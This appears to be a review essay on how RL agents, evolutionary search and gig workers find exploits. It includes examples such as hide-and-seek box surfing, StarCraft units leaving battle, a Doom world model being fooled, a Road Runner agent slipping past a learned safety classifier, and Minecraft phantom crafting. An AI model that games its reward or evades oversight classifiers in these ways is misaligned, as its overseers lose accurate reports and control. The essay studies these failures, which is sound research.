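Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to prepare. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents earned nothing directly for touching boxes or ramps.

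Both teams learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, a more complex policy-gradient method. Because both kept learning, each improvement by one team changed what worked for the other.

**Running away.** In early versions, the yard had no edge and the reward depended only on who could see whom. This led hiders to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, as Dharna and colleagues recount. They say that the hiders would always win this way, while Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's announcement, says that hiders learned endless running only in rare cases. Both could be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but were unbeatable once they had. The researchers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues do not say how many episodes the running took to appear.

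**Forts and ramps.** With the boundary in place, the agents began to play as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make forts. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to a fort and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to stop them by dragging the ramps to the edge of the yard during the preparation phase and locking them there. These figures are rounded, and in a separate measurement the default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach this stage. None of this was an exploit, and the researchers thought the game would develop no further.

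**Box surfing.** After a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers were bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it across the yard to the fort. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it by its handles, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. The simulated agents are spheres without feet. Their move action applies a force to their own body whether or not they are on the ground, and their grab action binds the box to them. An agent on top of a box can therefore move it by grabbing it and moving itself.

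The seekers probably could not have found this exploit at the start, because an untrained agent would hardly ever be on top of a box, holding it and moving towards a fort all at once. But the seekers had already learned to climb ramps in ordinary play, and the hiders had left the ramps at the edge, where a box could be next to them. A seeker was then much more likely to end up riding a box by accident.

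The hiders responded by locking every box before building. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this, so the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. Reward was therefore a poor guide to what the agents had discovered. Box movement was not much better, since it rose only slightly when the surfing began. Someone who looked at these charts without watching the games could easily have missed the exploit.

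**Ramps through walls.** According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the yard at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The fault was in the contact physics of MuJoCo, the simulation engine, which lets colliding bodies overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. A ramp wedged hard into a corner can probably get deep enough into the wall to come out on the far side. Baker and colleagues report when each of the six main stages of play emerged, but not when this trick did.

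OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. They are not hard to explain, though, and box surfing does not look hard to perform. A person who climbed onto a box, held it and pressed the move button would discover the effect at once. Baker and colleagues did not compare the agents with human players, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have missed it. People may be more likely to miss the ramp trick, since few players would keep shoving a ramp into a corner without some reason to expect a result.

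In one variant of the game, the hiders found a surprising strategy that did not rely on a bug. The researchers scattered 50 food pellets around the yard, rewarded seekers for collecting them and penalized hiders for each one lost. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort over the food as the researchers had expected. They could do this because the rules only prevented seekers from moving themselves during that phase.

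The researchers also varied a penalty for hiders who went too near the wall. Without it, the trapping strategy took half as long to appear. When it applied throughout the episode, the strategy took twice as long, and the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, but did so by staying in the middle and pushing them with a long box.

How much the agents discovered also depended on choices unrelated to the physics. Each training update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of experience. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never got as far as defending against ramps. They also never got that far when one hider faced one seeker in a yard without interior or exterior walls. The hider just ran away and used boxes as moving shields. A researcher who had run only these versions would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that the simulator was sound.

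### Exploiting the software around the game

The StarCraft II units that ran off the battlefield and left the built-in AI to fight for them were exploiting the connection between the training software and the game. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had assumed from the rising rewards that the agents were learning to fight, until it looked at their behaviour.

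*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which presents the finished benchmark, offers a setting that, like the one in these early experiments, has no intermediate rewards. Agents receive +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, and they receive the same +1 if somebody else wins the battle for them. Winning honestly by chance can be very hard. In one of the benchmark's battles, three ranged units face five enemies that are strong against them, and they can win only by leading the enemies around the map for at least 100 steps and killing them one at a time. Leaving the battlefield takes little more than repeating one move command, so an agent that varies its actions at random will discover how to leave long before it discovers how to win.

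The built-in AI could also have helped the agents without anyone leaving. In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under attack fires back without an order. The benchmark's designers made copies of the agents' units with this automatic response turned off and left the enemy's units unchanged. They wanted the agents to discover tactics on their own, and an agent whose units fired back without orders could have earned some of its reward by doing nothing.

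In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the environment was itself a neural network. In the task, taken from the shooting game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned imitation of the game, called a world model.

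In early experiments, the controller sometimes moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing for a whole episode. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Doom doesn't allow this. The world model had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be wrong when the controller did things that rarely happened in random play. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory.

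To fix this, they made the world model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random its predictions are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
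| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player acting at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the world model's monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it did not need to find an exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored worse in training but far better in the real game. A trick that depends on one precise error stops working when the error comes and goes at random, but dodging still works.

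Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolution strategy instead of policy gradient. They tested 64 versions of the controller at a time and ran each one 16 times. The method is related to the one that found the blinking platforms in Qbert, and it has no more information about what counts as cheating than REINFORCE does.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Saunders and colleagues describe an exploit that learning agents are known to discover. The agent lets itself die at a precise moment, which sends it back to repeat part of the first level. It earns more by repeating that part than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

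The fault here is in how the game itself treats a lost life, and the agent only has to get the timing right. Saunders and colleagues remark that no human player would get stuck this way, since the higher levels give more reward to anyone who learns to play them. The agent gets stuck because the policy-gradient update compares each reward with the agent's current average. While it is still bad at the second level, it gets a below-average reward whenever it goes there, so it learns to go there less.

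Their experiment also shows what can happen when somebody blocks an exploit. A person watched an agent play for four and a half hours and stepped in whenever it was about to die on the first level. The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate these interventions and let it take over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the classifier presumably did not recognize the danger.

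The agent had also died in a few bursts earlier in training, but its reward fell during those. They were ordinary accidents that the classifier missed. The later deaths raised the reward, so the agent learned to repeat them. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and trained it again. This cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been, but not to zero.

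A company that patches its app is in a similar position to the classifier's designers. The important difference is that workers can deliberately search for a way around the patch. DoorDash drivers who could no longer see their tips knew what they were missing and looked for a way to get it back. The Road Runner agent got past the classifier without looking for a way to do so, because it kept varying its behaviour slightly and one version worked.

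### The evolved radio

The circuit that turned out to be a radio came from a search that used neither a simulator nor a policy gradient. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by setting electronic switches. A genetic algorithm treated each set of switch positions as an individual. It built each circuit, measured its output, and combined the settings of the better circuits to make the next generation, with the best ones carried over unchanged.

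The goal was a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, but randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had no partial successes to improve. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise. Circuits scored higher the closer their frequency was to the target and the steadier it stayed over 20 measurements, which together took two milliseconds.

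This scoring rule rewarded a circuit for amplifying any signal, and it checked steadiness for only an instant. Radio signals from nearby computers were stable enough over that instant that a circuit could score well by amplifying them.

Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, but the copper tracks on the circuit board served as one. They were connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person's hand came near.

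Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They would start again only if the computer rebuilt them by setting the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that they relied on an electric charge left behind by that sequence.

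In 10 of 20 runs, the search also produced what the researchers wanted, an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. These successes are harder to explain than the radio, which had a fairly simple explanation once somebody traced the wires. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent, and a simulation of the circuit did not oscillate at all, even when it included the stray capacitance the researchers expected. So a solution can be unexplained without being an exploit.

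Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio. A simulation's programmer must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit. The programmer would have had no reason to include the computers across the room. An agent in a simulator can exploit the programmers' mistakes, but a search on real equipment can also exploit things that no programmer considered.

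People also exploit real equipment at work. The people who hung phones in trees near Whole Foods stores exploited the physical location of a signal, but they already had the idea that being closer would bring more work. The genetic algorithm had no model of radio and arrived at an aerial by keeping whichever arrangement of switches scored best.

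## How trials, resets and noise decide what is found

A search like the one that produced the radio finds an exploit sooner when it can make more attempts and build on a partial success, and when the score shows more clearly that something worked.

### The chance of hitting on an exploit

Suppose an exploit turns up with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one outcome does not affect the next. The chance of missing the exploit N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of finding it at least once is:

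1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an exploit turns up once in ten million trials, and 10,000 workers each try one new variation on their routine every week. In a year they make 520,000 trials and have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. They would need 13 years for an even chance. An RL agent that plays 100 million episodes is almost certain to find it. That number of episodes is realistic, since the hide-and-seek agents had played 380 million by the time they were surfing on boxes.

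The calculation assumes that a success is obvious and that p never changes. It also assumes that p is the same for workers and agents, which is the most doubtful assumption. A driver who understands supply and demand may think of a group log-off within a month, while agents that act at random would almost never all log off at once.

A real system may contain many exploits, some much rarer than others. The table applies the formula to five of them.

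| Chance per trial | Found by workers in 520,000 trials | Found by an agent in 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 41% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 5% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.05% | 10% |

If a system contained exactly these five exploits, the workers would find 1.5 of them on average and the agent would find 3.7. The agent makes 192 times as many trials but finds only about two more exploits, which the workers would almost certainly miss.

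Software testers see the same pattern when they look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured it on almost 300 open-source programs. They then explained it with a model that adds up 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the bugs, each with its own p. With 512 machines instead of one, a fuzzer would find the same vulnerabilities in under a minute instead of 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines, not just adding a few. (They did not run all these machines. They recorded real fuzzing runs and rescaled the times, which assumes that machines can share work at no cost.)

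More computing power therefore mostly makes the easy discoveries come sooner. LibXML2, a library for reading XML files, was an exception. The fuzzer's coverage of its code rose unexpectedly late in the run, so a search that seems stalled may be about to get past an obstacle.

### Saving progress

An exploit that takes several steps is much easier to find if the searcher can save its place. Suppose an exploit needs four unusual steps in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance of happening at random. A searcher that must start again after every failure needs about 100 million attempts on average, because all four steps have to happen in the same attempt. If it can save after each step, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 400 in all. Saving therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 250,000, a far bigger advantage than the agent's 192-fold lead in trials.

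Saving helps only if the searcher can tell which steps are worth saving. The first three steps may not change the score, so the searcher needs some other sign of progress.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) uses novelty as that sign. The algorithm was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may have to perform hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. Standard RL agents had never finished its first level, even after up to 22 billion frames of play. Other researchers had added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such agents still fail to return to promising places, for two reasons. An agent may use up the bonus along one route, wander off to another area, and then have no incentive to return to where it left off. And because it keeps mixing random actions into its play,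 it often fails to get back to a distant place even when it has an incentive.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. An archive of every frame would be unmanageably large, so the algorithm shrinks each image to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey. Frames that look the same at this size count as one "cell". For each cell, the archive holds a saved copy of the game and the best route there so far. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

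1. It picks a cell at random, with better odds for cells that it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones. No cell's odds ever fall to zero.
2. It loads the saved game.
3. It plays random actions for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and updates an old cell if it has found a route with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.

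This phase involves no neural network and no learning in the usual sense, yet 57 of 100 runs finished the first level within 1.2 billion frames. Loading a saved game instead of replaying the route to it cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of Go-Explore that can also use knowledge of the game to choose cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, a cell is more likely to be chosen if the spots beside it are missing from the archive or if the player there holds more keys than on any other visit. Its odds fall tenfold for each level it is behind the furthest one reached. The paper also tests a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method used to train the hide-and-seek agents, found no reward in a billion frames,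 while Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach all four shelves.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes GowU (short for Go-With-Uncertainty), which has no archive of cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, it runs four groups of 32 copies of the game. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for a short stretch, and any copy that loses a life counts as dead. The algorithm then picks a winner among the living copies in each group and restarts the dead ones from the winner's position. After 10 to 20 rounds, it moves the whole group to the winner's position. If every copy in a group dies, they all go back a few saves and try again.

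The winner is the copy with the most reward, or, if copies tie, the one in the least familiar situation. To estimate familiarity, GowU trains a neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network from the same image. The predictions are good for images like those it has already seen and poor for new ones, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar situation. Rewards are rare in these games, so ties are common and the prediction error often decides the winner.

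When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the measure and chose the winner at random from the survivors, GowU did not complete even the first level. It could still save and restore games as often as before. The full version scored over 98,000 on average after 400 million frames. The test used only eight runs of one game, but the difference is large enough to show that resets are of little use to a searcher with no idea of which states deserve them. (Both Go-Explore and GowU also found bugs in Montezuma's Revenge.)

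Mhammedi and Cohan give a simplified example of why cloning works. A path forks many times, and each wrong turn leads into a maze where two-thirds of the exits are dead ends. A single walker choosing at random must guess right at every fork, so getting through 30 forks would take about a billion walks on average. With cloning, walkers who hit a dead end restart beside a random survivor, and at least a quarter of the group can be expected to stay on the right path, however long it is. This works because walkers who take a wrong turn soon hit a dead end. If the maze had no dead ends, no walkers would be restarted and cloning wouldn't help.

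Workers can rarely return to an earlier state. A driver cannot replay last Friday evening with the same passengers and prices, and the platform's software may keep a record of what the driver did. Account therapy in Jakarta is in effect a reset, but it takes a week and may not work. Software on the driver's phone is easier to reset. Anyone trying to see hidden DoorDash tips through the old app could delete the app after a mistake and start again, which may partly explain how drivers found a trick with so many steps.

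A searcher can also return to an earlier state by repeating the steps that led there. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that does this with a learned policy. It is less efficient than loading a saved game, but it still averaged over 97,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge when given knowledge of the game's layout. In the four-step example, someone who can repeat each earlier step nine times out of ten needs about 470 attempts, compared with 400 with a perfect reset. A practised worker therefore gets most of the benefit of a reset in repeatable situations, such as using a phone menu, but not in Friday-night traffic.

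### Telling a gain from luck

So far, a successful trial has been easy to recognize. But a driver's pay varies for many reasons, so it may be hard to tell whether a tactic worked or the week was just a good one.

Suppose a tactic raises a driver's average pay by $1 an hour, and hourly pay has a standard deviation of $5, meaning that most hours fall within $5 of the average. By a common rule of thumb, the driver needs to work 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)² hours under each tactic to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the gain, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Here that is 16 × 25, or 400 hours, so testing both the old and new tactics takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. A gain of 10 cents an hour would take a hundred times as long to detect.

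Large gains are much easier to see. The DoorDash drivers who declined low-paying orders earned $8.74 an hour more than those who accepted everything. With the same variation in pay, a driver could detect that gap after about five hours under each tactic. If hourly pay varied by $10, it would take 21 hours, more than twice as long as those drivers' comparison lasted. So lone workers can find tactics that make a big difference, but they will probably miss small improvements, including small first steps towards something better.

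Drivers can solve much of this problem by pooling their results on a forum. If 1,000 drivers split into two equal groups, each driver needs to work only 48 minutes to produce the same 800 hours of data. But this assumes that the groups are alike, that hours are independent and that everyone reports honestly. Experienced drivers may be the first to adopt a new tactic, and drivers with good results may be more likely to post them. A rainy evening also raises everyone's pay at once, so 1,000 drivers working the same 48 minutes do not produce 1,000 independent results.

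Pooling real pay data has taken far more effort than this. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. The drivers had to request their records under data protection law, and Uber typically answered each request with more than 40 files. The research took two years of work with drivers and organizers, and aimed to audit Uber's pay rather than to find ways around it.

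Binns and colleagues also found that pay became noisier after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in 2023. Uber used to calculate prices from distance and time and take a fixed share. Dynamic pricing sets the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately for each trip, using some factors that Uber does not disclose. Afterwards, drivers could no longer predict what a trip would pay from similar earlier trips. The driver's app does not show the passenger's fare, and Uber forbids drivers to ask for it. A change like this can also ruin a test already under way, because the hours before and after it come from different systems.

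The owner of a simulator can turn off much of its noise. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the first phase of Go-Explore in a deterministic version of the game, where the same actions from the same start always give the same result. One trial there is therefore enough to show that a sequence of actions scores higher.

A sequence found this way may fail if anything changes, much as the blinking-platform trick in Qbert usually failed from slightly different starting points. Go-Explore therefore needs a second phase, in which an RL agent learns to achieve the same score while the game randomly delays or repeats the agent's actions. Training begins near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. Only 40 percent of attempts to learn from a single run succeeded, but all five attempts that used ten runs did. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their Atari agents for 15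 to 20 billion frames in this phase, far more than the 600 million or fewer used for exploration.

### What a trial costs

In the runs where Go-Explore finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it needed an average of 640 million frames to do so. That is about 3,000 hours of play at the normal 60 frames a second, but the computation took 10.8 hours on a single machine with 22 processor cores. In that time, the algorithm ran about 1.6 million bursts of random exploration. If such a machine rents for $1 an hour, each burst costs less than a thousandth of a cent.

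A worker's trial costs far more, even if nothing goes wrong. Uber pays drivers only while they are carrying a passenger or on the way to one, so a driver who refuses trips to see what happens earns nothing during that time. Kejo gave up a week's income to test one theory. If each of the 520,000 trials in the first example cost a worker $10 in lost pay, the search would cost $5.2 million and have only a 5 percent chance of success.

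The discovery formula also applies to a worker's risk of dismissal. If each experiment carries a 1 percent risk that the platform closes the worker's account, someone who tries one a week has a 41 percent chance of losing the account within a year. An agent's environment resets after a disastrous episode, so the agent can keep trying things that nearly always end badly. A sensible worker avoids them and will therefore miss any exploit that can be found only through many such failures.

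Mhammedi and Cohan note that returning a physical system to an arbitrary earlier state is often impractical. An RL agent trained on a live delivery platform would also face noise, delays and closed accounts, as workers do, so much of RL agents' advantage over workers comes from the simulator.

### Attempts that are not really new

The discovery formula treats 100 million episodes as 100 million fresh attempts, which greatly overstates how much an RL agent tries, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common and everything else rarer. The chance of discovery depends on search breadth, the number of really different behaviours that a searcher tries. If only one episode in a thousand tries something really different, 100 million episodes amount to 100,000 trials, and the chance of finding the one-in-ten-million exploit falls to 1 percent, below the workers' 5 percent. In this example,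 the agent loses its advantage once fewer than about one episode in 190 tries something new.

Restarting training from scratch does not necessarily lead to new strategies. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), 20 separate training runs on an ice hockey game ended in only two strategies.

Repetition can also help. The hide-and-seek agents became far more likely to surf on a box after they had practised using ramps, so earlier training had raised p for that exploit. Because the formula assumes a fixed p, its result can be too high or too low.

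Researchers have studied this narrowing in language models that learn by RL to solve problems with checkable answers. Solving a maths problem is not an exploit, but the training works the same way, and researchers can compare the model before and after. If the original model can solve the same problems given more tries, RL has mainly made it more reliable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which trained models did better than the original on the first try but could do worse when both had many tries.

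Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from on physics and maths problems. Yang gave each model eight tries per problem and counted the problems that one model solved and the other always got wrong. The problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5 percent held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. In a smaller training experiment, reward improved a model's success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once by itself.

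A model may still be able to use the approaches it neglects. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave a trained model only the opening of kinds of solution it hardly ever used, and the share it completed rose from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. The model could still carry out these solutions but had almost stopped starting them. Similarly, an RL agent may be able to perform an exploit it has become very unlikely to begin.

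Other results complicate this account. Researchers often track narrowing by entropy, a measure of how random a model's choices are. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) shows entropy falling steadily during standard RL. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or rewords the same answer less often, without losing any strategies. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear case of broadening in a model trained to turn descriptions of programs into checkable specifications. Within 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the original did not, and the original solved only one that the trained model missed.

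Even 256 tries cannot show that a model is incapable of something. By the discovery formula, a solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance per try would fail to appear in 256 tries about 77 percent of the time. With eight tries, even a 1 in 20 solution would fail to appear about two times in three. These experiments can show that training makes some behaviours rare or common, but they provide little evidence about the very rare behaviours that matter most in a search of 100 million episodes.

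How much a search narrows also depends on its design. *Rewarding the Rare* found that giving extra reward for unusual solutions kept entropy from collapsing. Go-Explore favours neglected cells, and after 1.2 billion frames it was still finding new ones at a steady rate. The number of attempts is a much better guide to how widely an algorithm like this has searched than it is for a standard RL agent.

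Workers also repeat trials, and the forums that help them judge tactics despite noisy results can increase the repetition. A thousand drivers who all test the same tactic quickly learn whether it works, but they test only one. #DeclineNow even suspended members who questioned its single rule. If nine in ten of the 10,000 workers copied somebody else's tactic each week, only 52,000 of their 520,000 trials would be new, and their chance of finding the exploit would fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

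## What prior knowledge hides and what it reveals

Thousands of workers may try only a few different things, partly because they copy each other and partly because most of the alternatives look pointless. A driver who wants higher pay will experiment with which orders to accept and where to wait, but probably won't open and close the app's help page forty times to see whether fares change. A searcher's prior, meaning what it expects before trying anything, determines what it tries first and what it never tries.

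### How a prior orders a search

Suppose a task offers ten buttons at every step, and only one looks sensible. An agent with no prior knowledge presses each button 10 percent of the time. An experienced person presses the sensible one 99.1 percent of the time and each of the others 0.1 percent. The table shows their chances of finding each of three hypothetical exploits in a single attempt.

| What the exploit needs | Blank-slate agent | Experienced person |
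|---|---|---|
| Three particular pointless presses at the start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Twenty sensible presses, then one pointless press | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,200 |
| Twenty sensible presses, then three pointless presses | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.2 billion |

The agent soon finds the exploit at the start, but the person will almost certainly miss it. The person has a good chance of finding the exploit that needs a single odd press after a long sensible sequence, which the agent will never reach. The last exploit is very hard for both, but a searcher with the person's habits and 100 million attempts would have an 8 percent chance of finding it. The 10,000 workers in the earlier example, who make 520,000 trials a year between them, would have about a 0.04 percent chance of finding it in a year.

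Researchers now build searchers of this kind by first training an agent to imitate people, which is called pretraining, and then training it further with RL.

The example treats people's odd button presses as slips, which is unfair because people can also press pointless buttons on purpose, as game testers do.

### A game without familiar clues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a simple browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways that hid familiar visual clues but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same.

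Each version had 120 players, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nobody played more than one version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was. They had up to 30 minutes.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
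| Empty space made to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these kinds of clue hidden at once | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. With all the clues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, since the slowest players were probably the most likely to quit.

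This game was too hard for the RL agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version without the familiar clues and needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. The agent, which got a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, took about 4 million actions on either version. Hiding the clues made little difference to it because it had never learned what a ladder or a princess was.

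The researchers then hid one kind of clue at a time in the small game. The agent was no slower when objects lost their familiar appearance, when decoys surrounded them, or when empty space looked solid. It needed nearly twice as many actions when things that worked the same way no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional neural network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. Even a blank-slate agent therefore has some prior, which comes from the design of its network. (These results average five training runs that succeeded and leave out any that failed, so they say little about how reliably the agent learned.)

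In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues hid everything on the screen except the player's position. People solved this game much faster than one whose graphics prevented them from using their priors. People who see only their position know that they must explore, but confusing graphics may keep them testing wrong ideas about what they see. A deep RL agent also solved a game faster when it received only its position than when it received the screen image.

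### What people skip

Another game in the 2018 study more closely resembles the search for exploits. It also had a robot and a princess, but rewards were hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The people had good reason to head straight for the princess. Nothing on the screen suggested that there was anything to collect, and heading for the princess is a good strategy in most games of this sort. But bugs are often in similar places, where nobody who understands the task has any reason to look. The random agent found the rewards because no prior knowledge steered it elsewhere. It would have done very badly in the larger game, which even an agent built for exploration could not finish.

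People may also have a good reason to skip an action. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an RL agent controlled the magnets of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which surprised the physicists who ran the machine. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it successfully.

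Because of their prior knowledge, the engineers missed a strategy that worked, but that knowledge had also protected an expensive machine. The agent had no such knowledge, and nobody had thought to write the restriction into its reward. Cautious workers likewise miss some exploits that they would not want.

### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and making tools, and almost everything in it requires a long sequence of sensible actions. To collect a single log, a player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive time steps, or three seconds. An agent with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each time step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

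In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to imitate human players. They recorded about 2,000 hours of paid players' key presses and mouse movements and trained a network to infer such actions from video. This network labelled some 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and a second network learned from them to predict a player's next action. This second network was a broad model of human play. The researchers also trained it further on videos of people starting a new world to make an "early-game" model.

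They then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe, with points for each item needed along the way. Each agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. The agent that started from random behaviour never learned to collect logs reliably. The one that started from the broad model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but could not smelt the iron. The one that started from the early-game model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its episodes. Human players given the same goal made one in 12 percent of theirs.

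According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that started from the broad model also discovered a bug. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. This phantom item requires no materials and is useless, but the reward function counted it as real. The agent learned to collect rewards this way, and without a real crafting table it could not make a wooden pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game model did not have this problem.

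The exploit shows both effects of a prior. An agent pressing buttons at random would rarely get as far as choosing a recipe. A human player could easily close the inventory too early by accident, but would see only a glitch, because an item that cannot be used has value only for a player whose score depends on what the inventory shows. The agent had enough human habits to reach the recipe book, but still acted randomly enough to close the inventory too early. Its reward then made this mistake more common.

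The researchers think the early-game model avoided the trap because it was more likely to craft things properly. Real tools lead to better materials and more reward later, so an agent that can already use them loses reward by taking the shortcut. Skill also mattered for the Road Runner agent, which kept dying on purpose because it was still bad at the next level.

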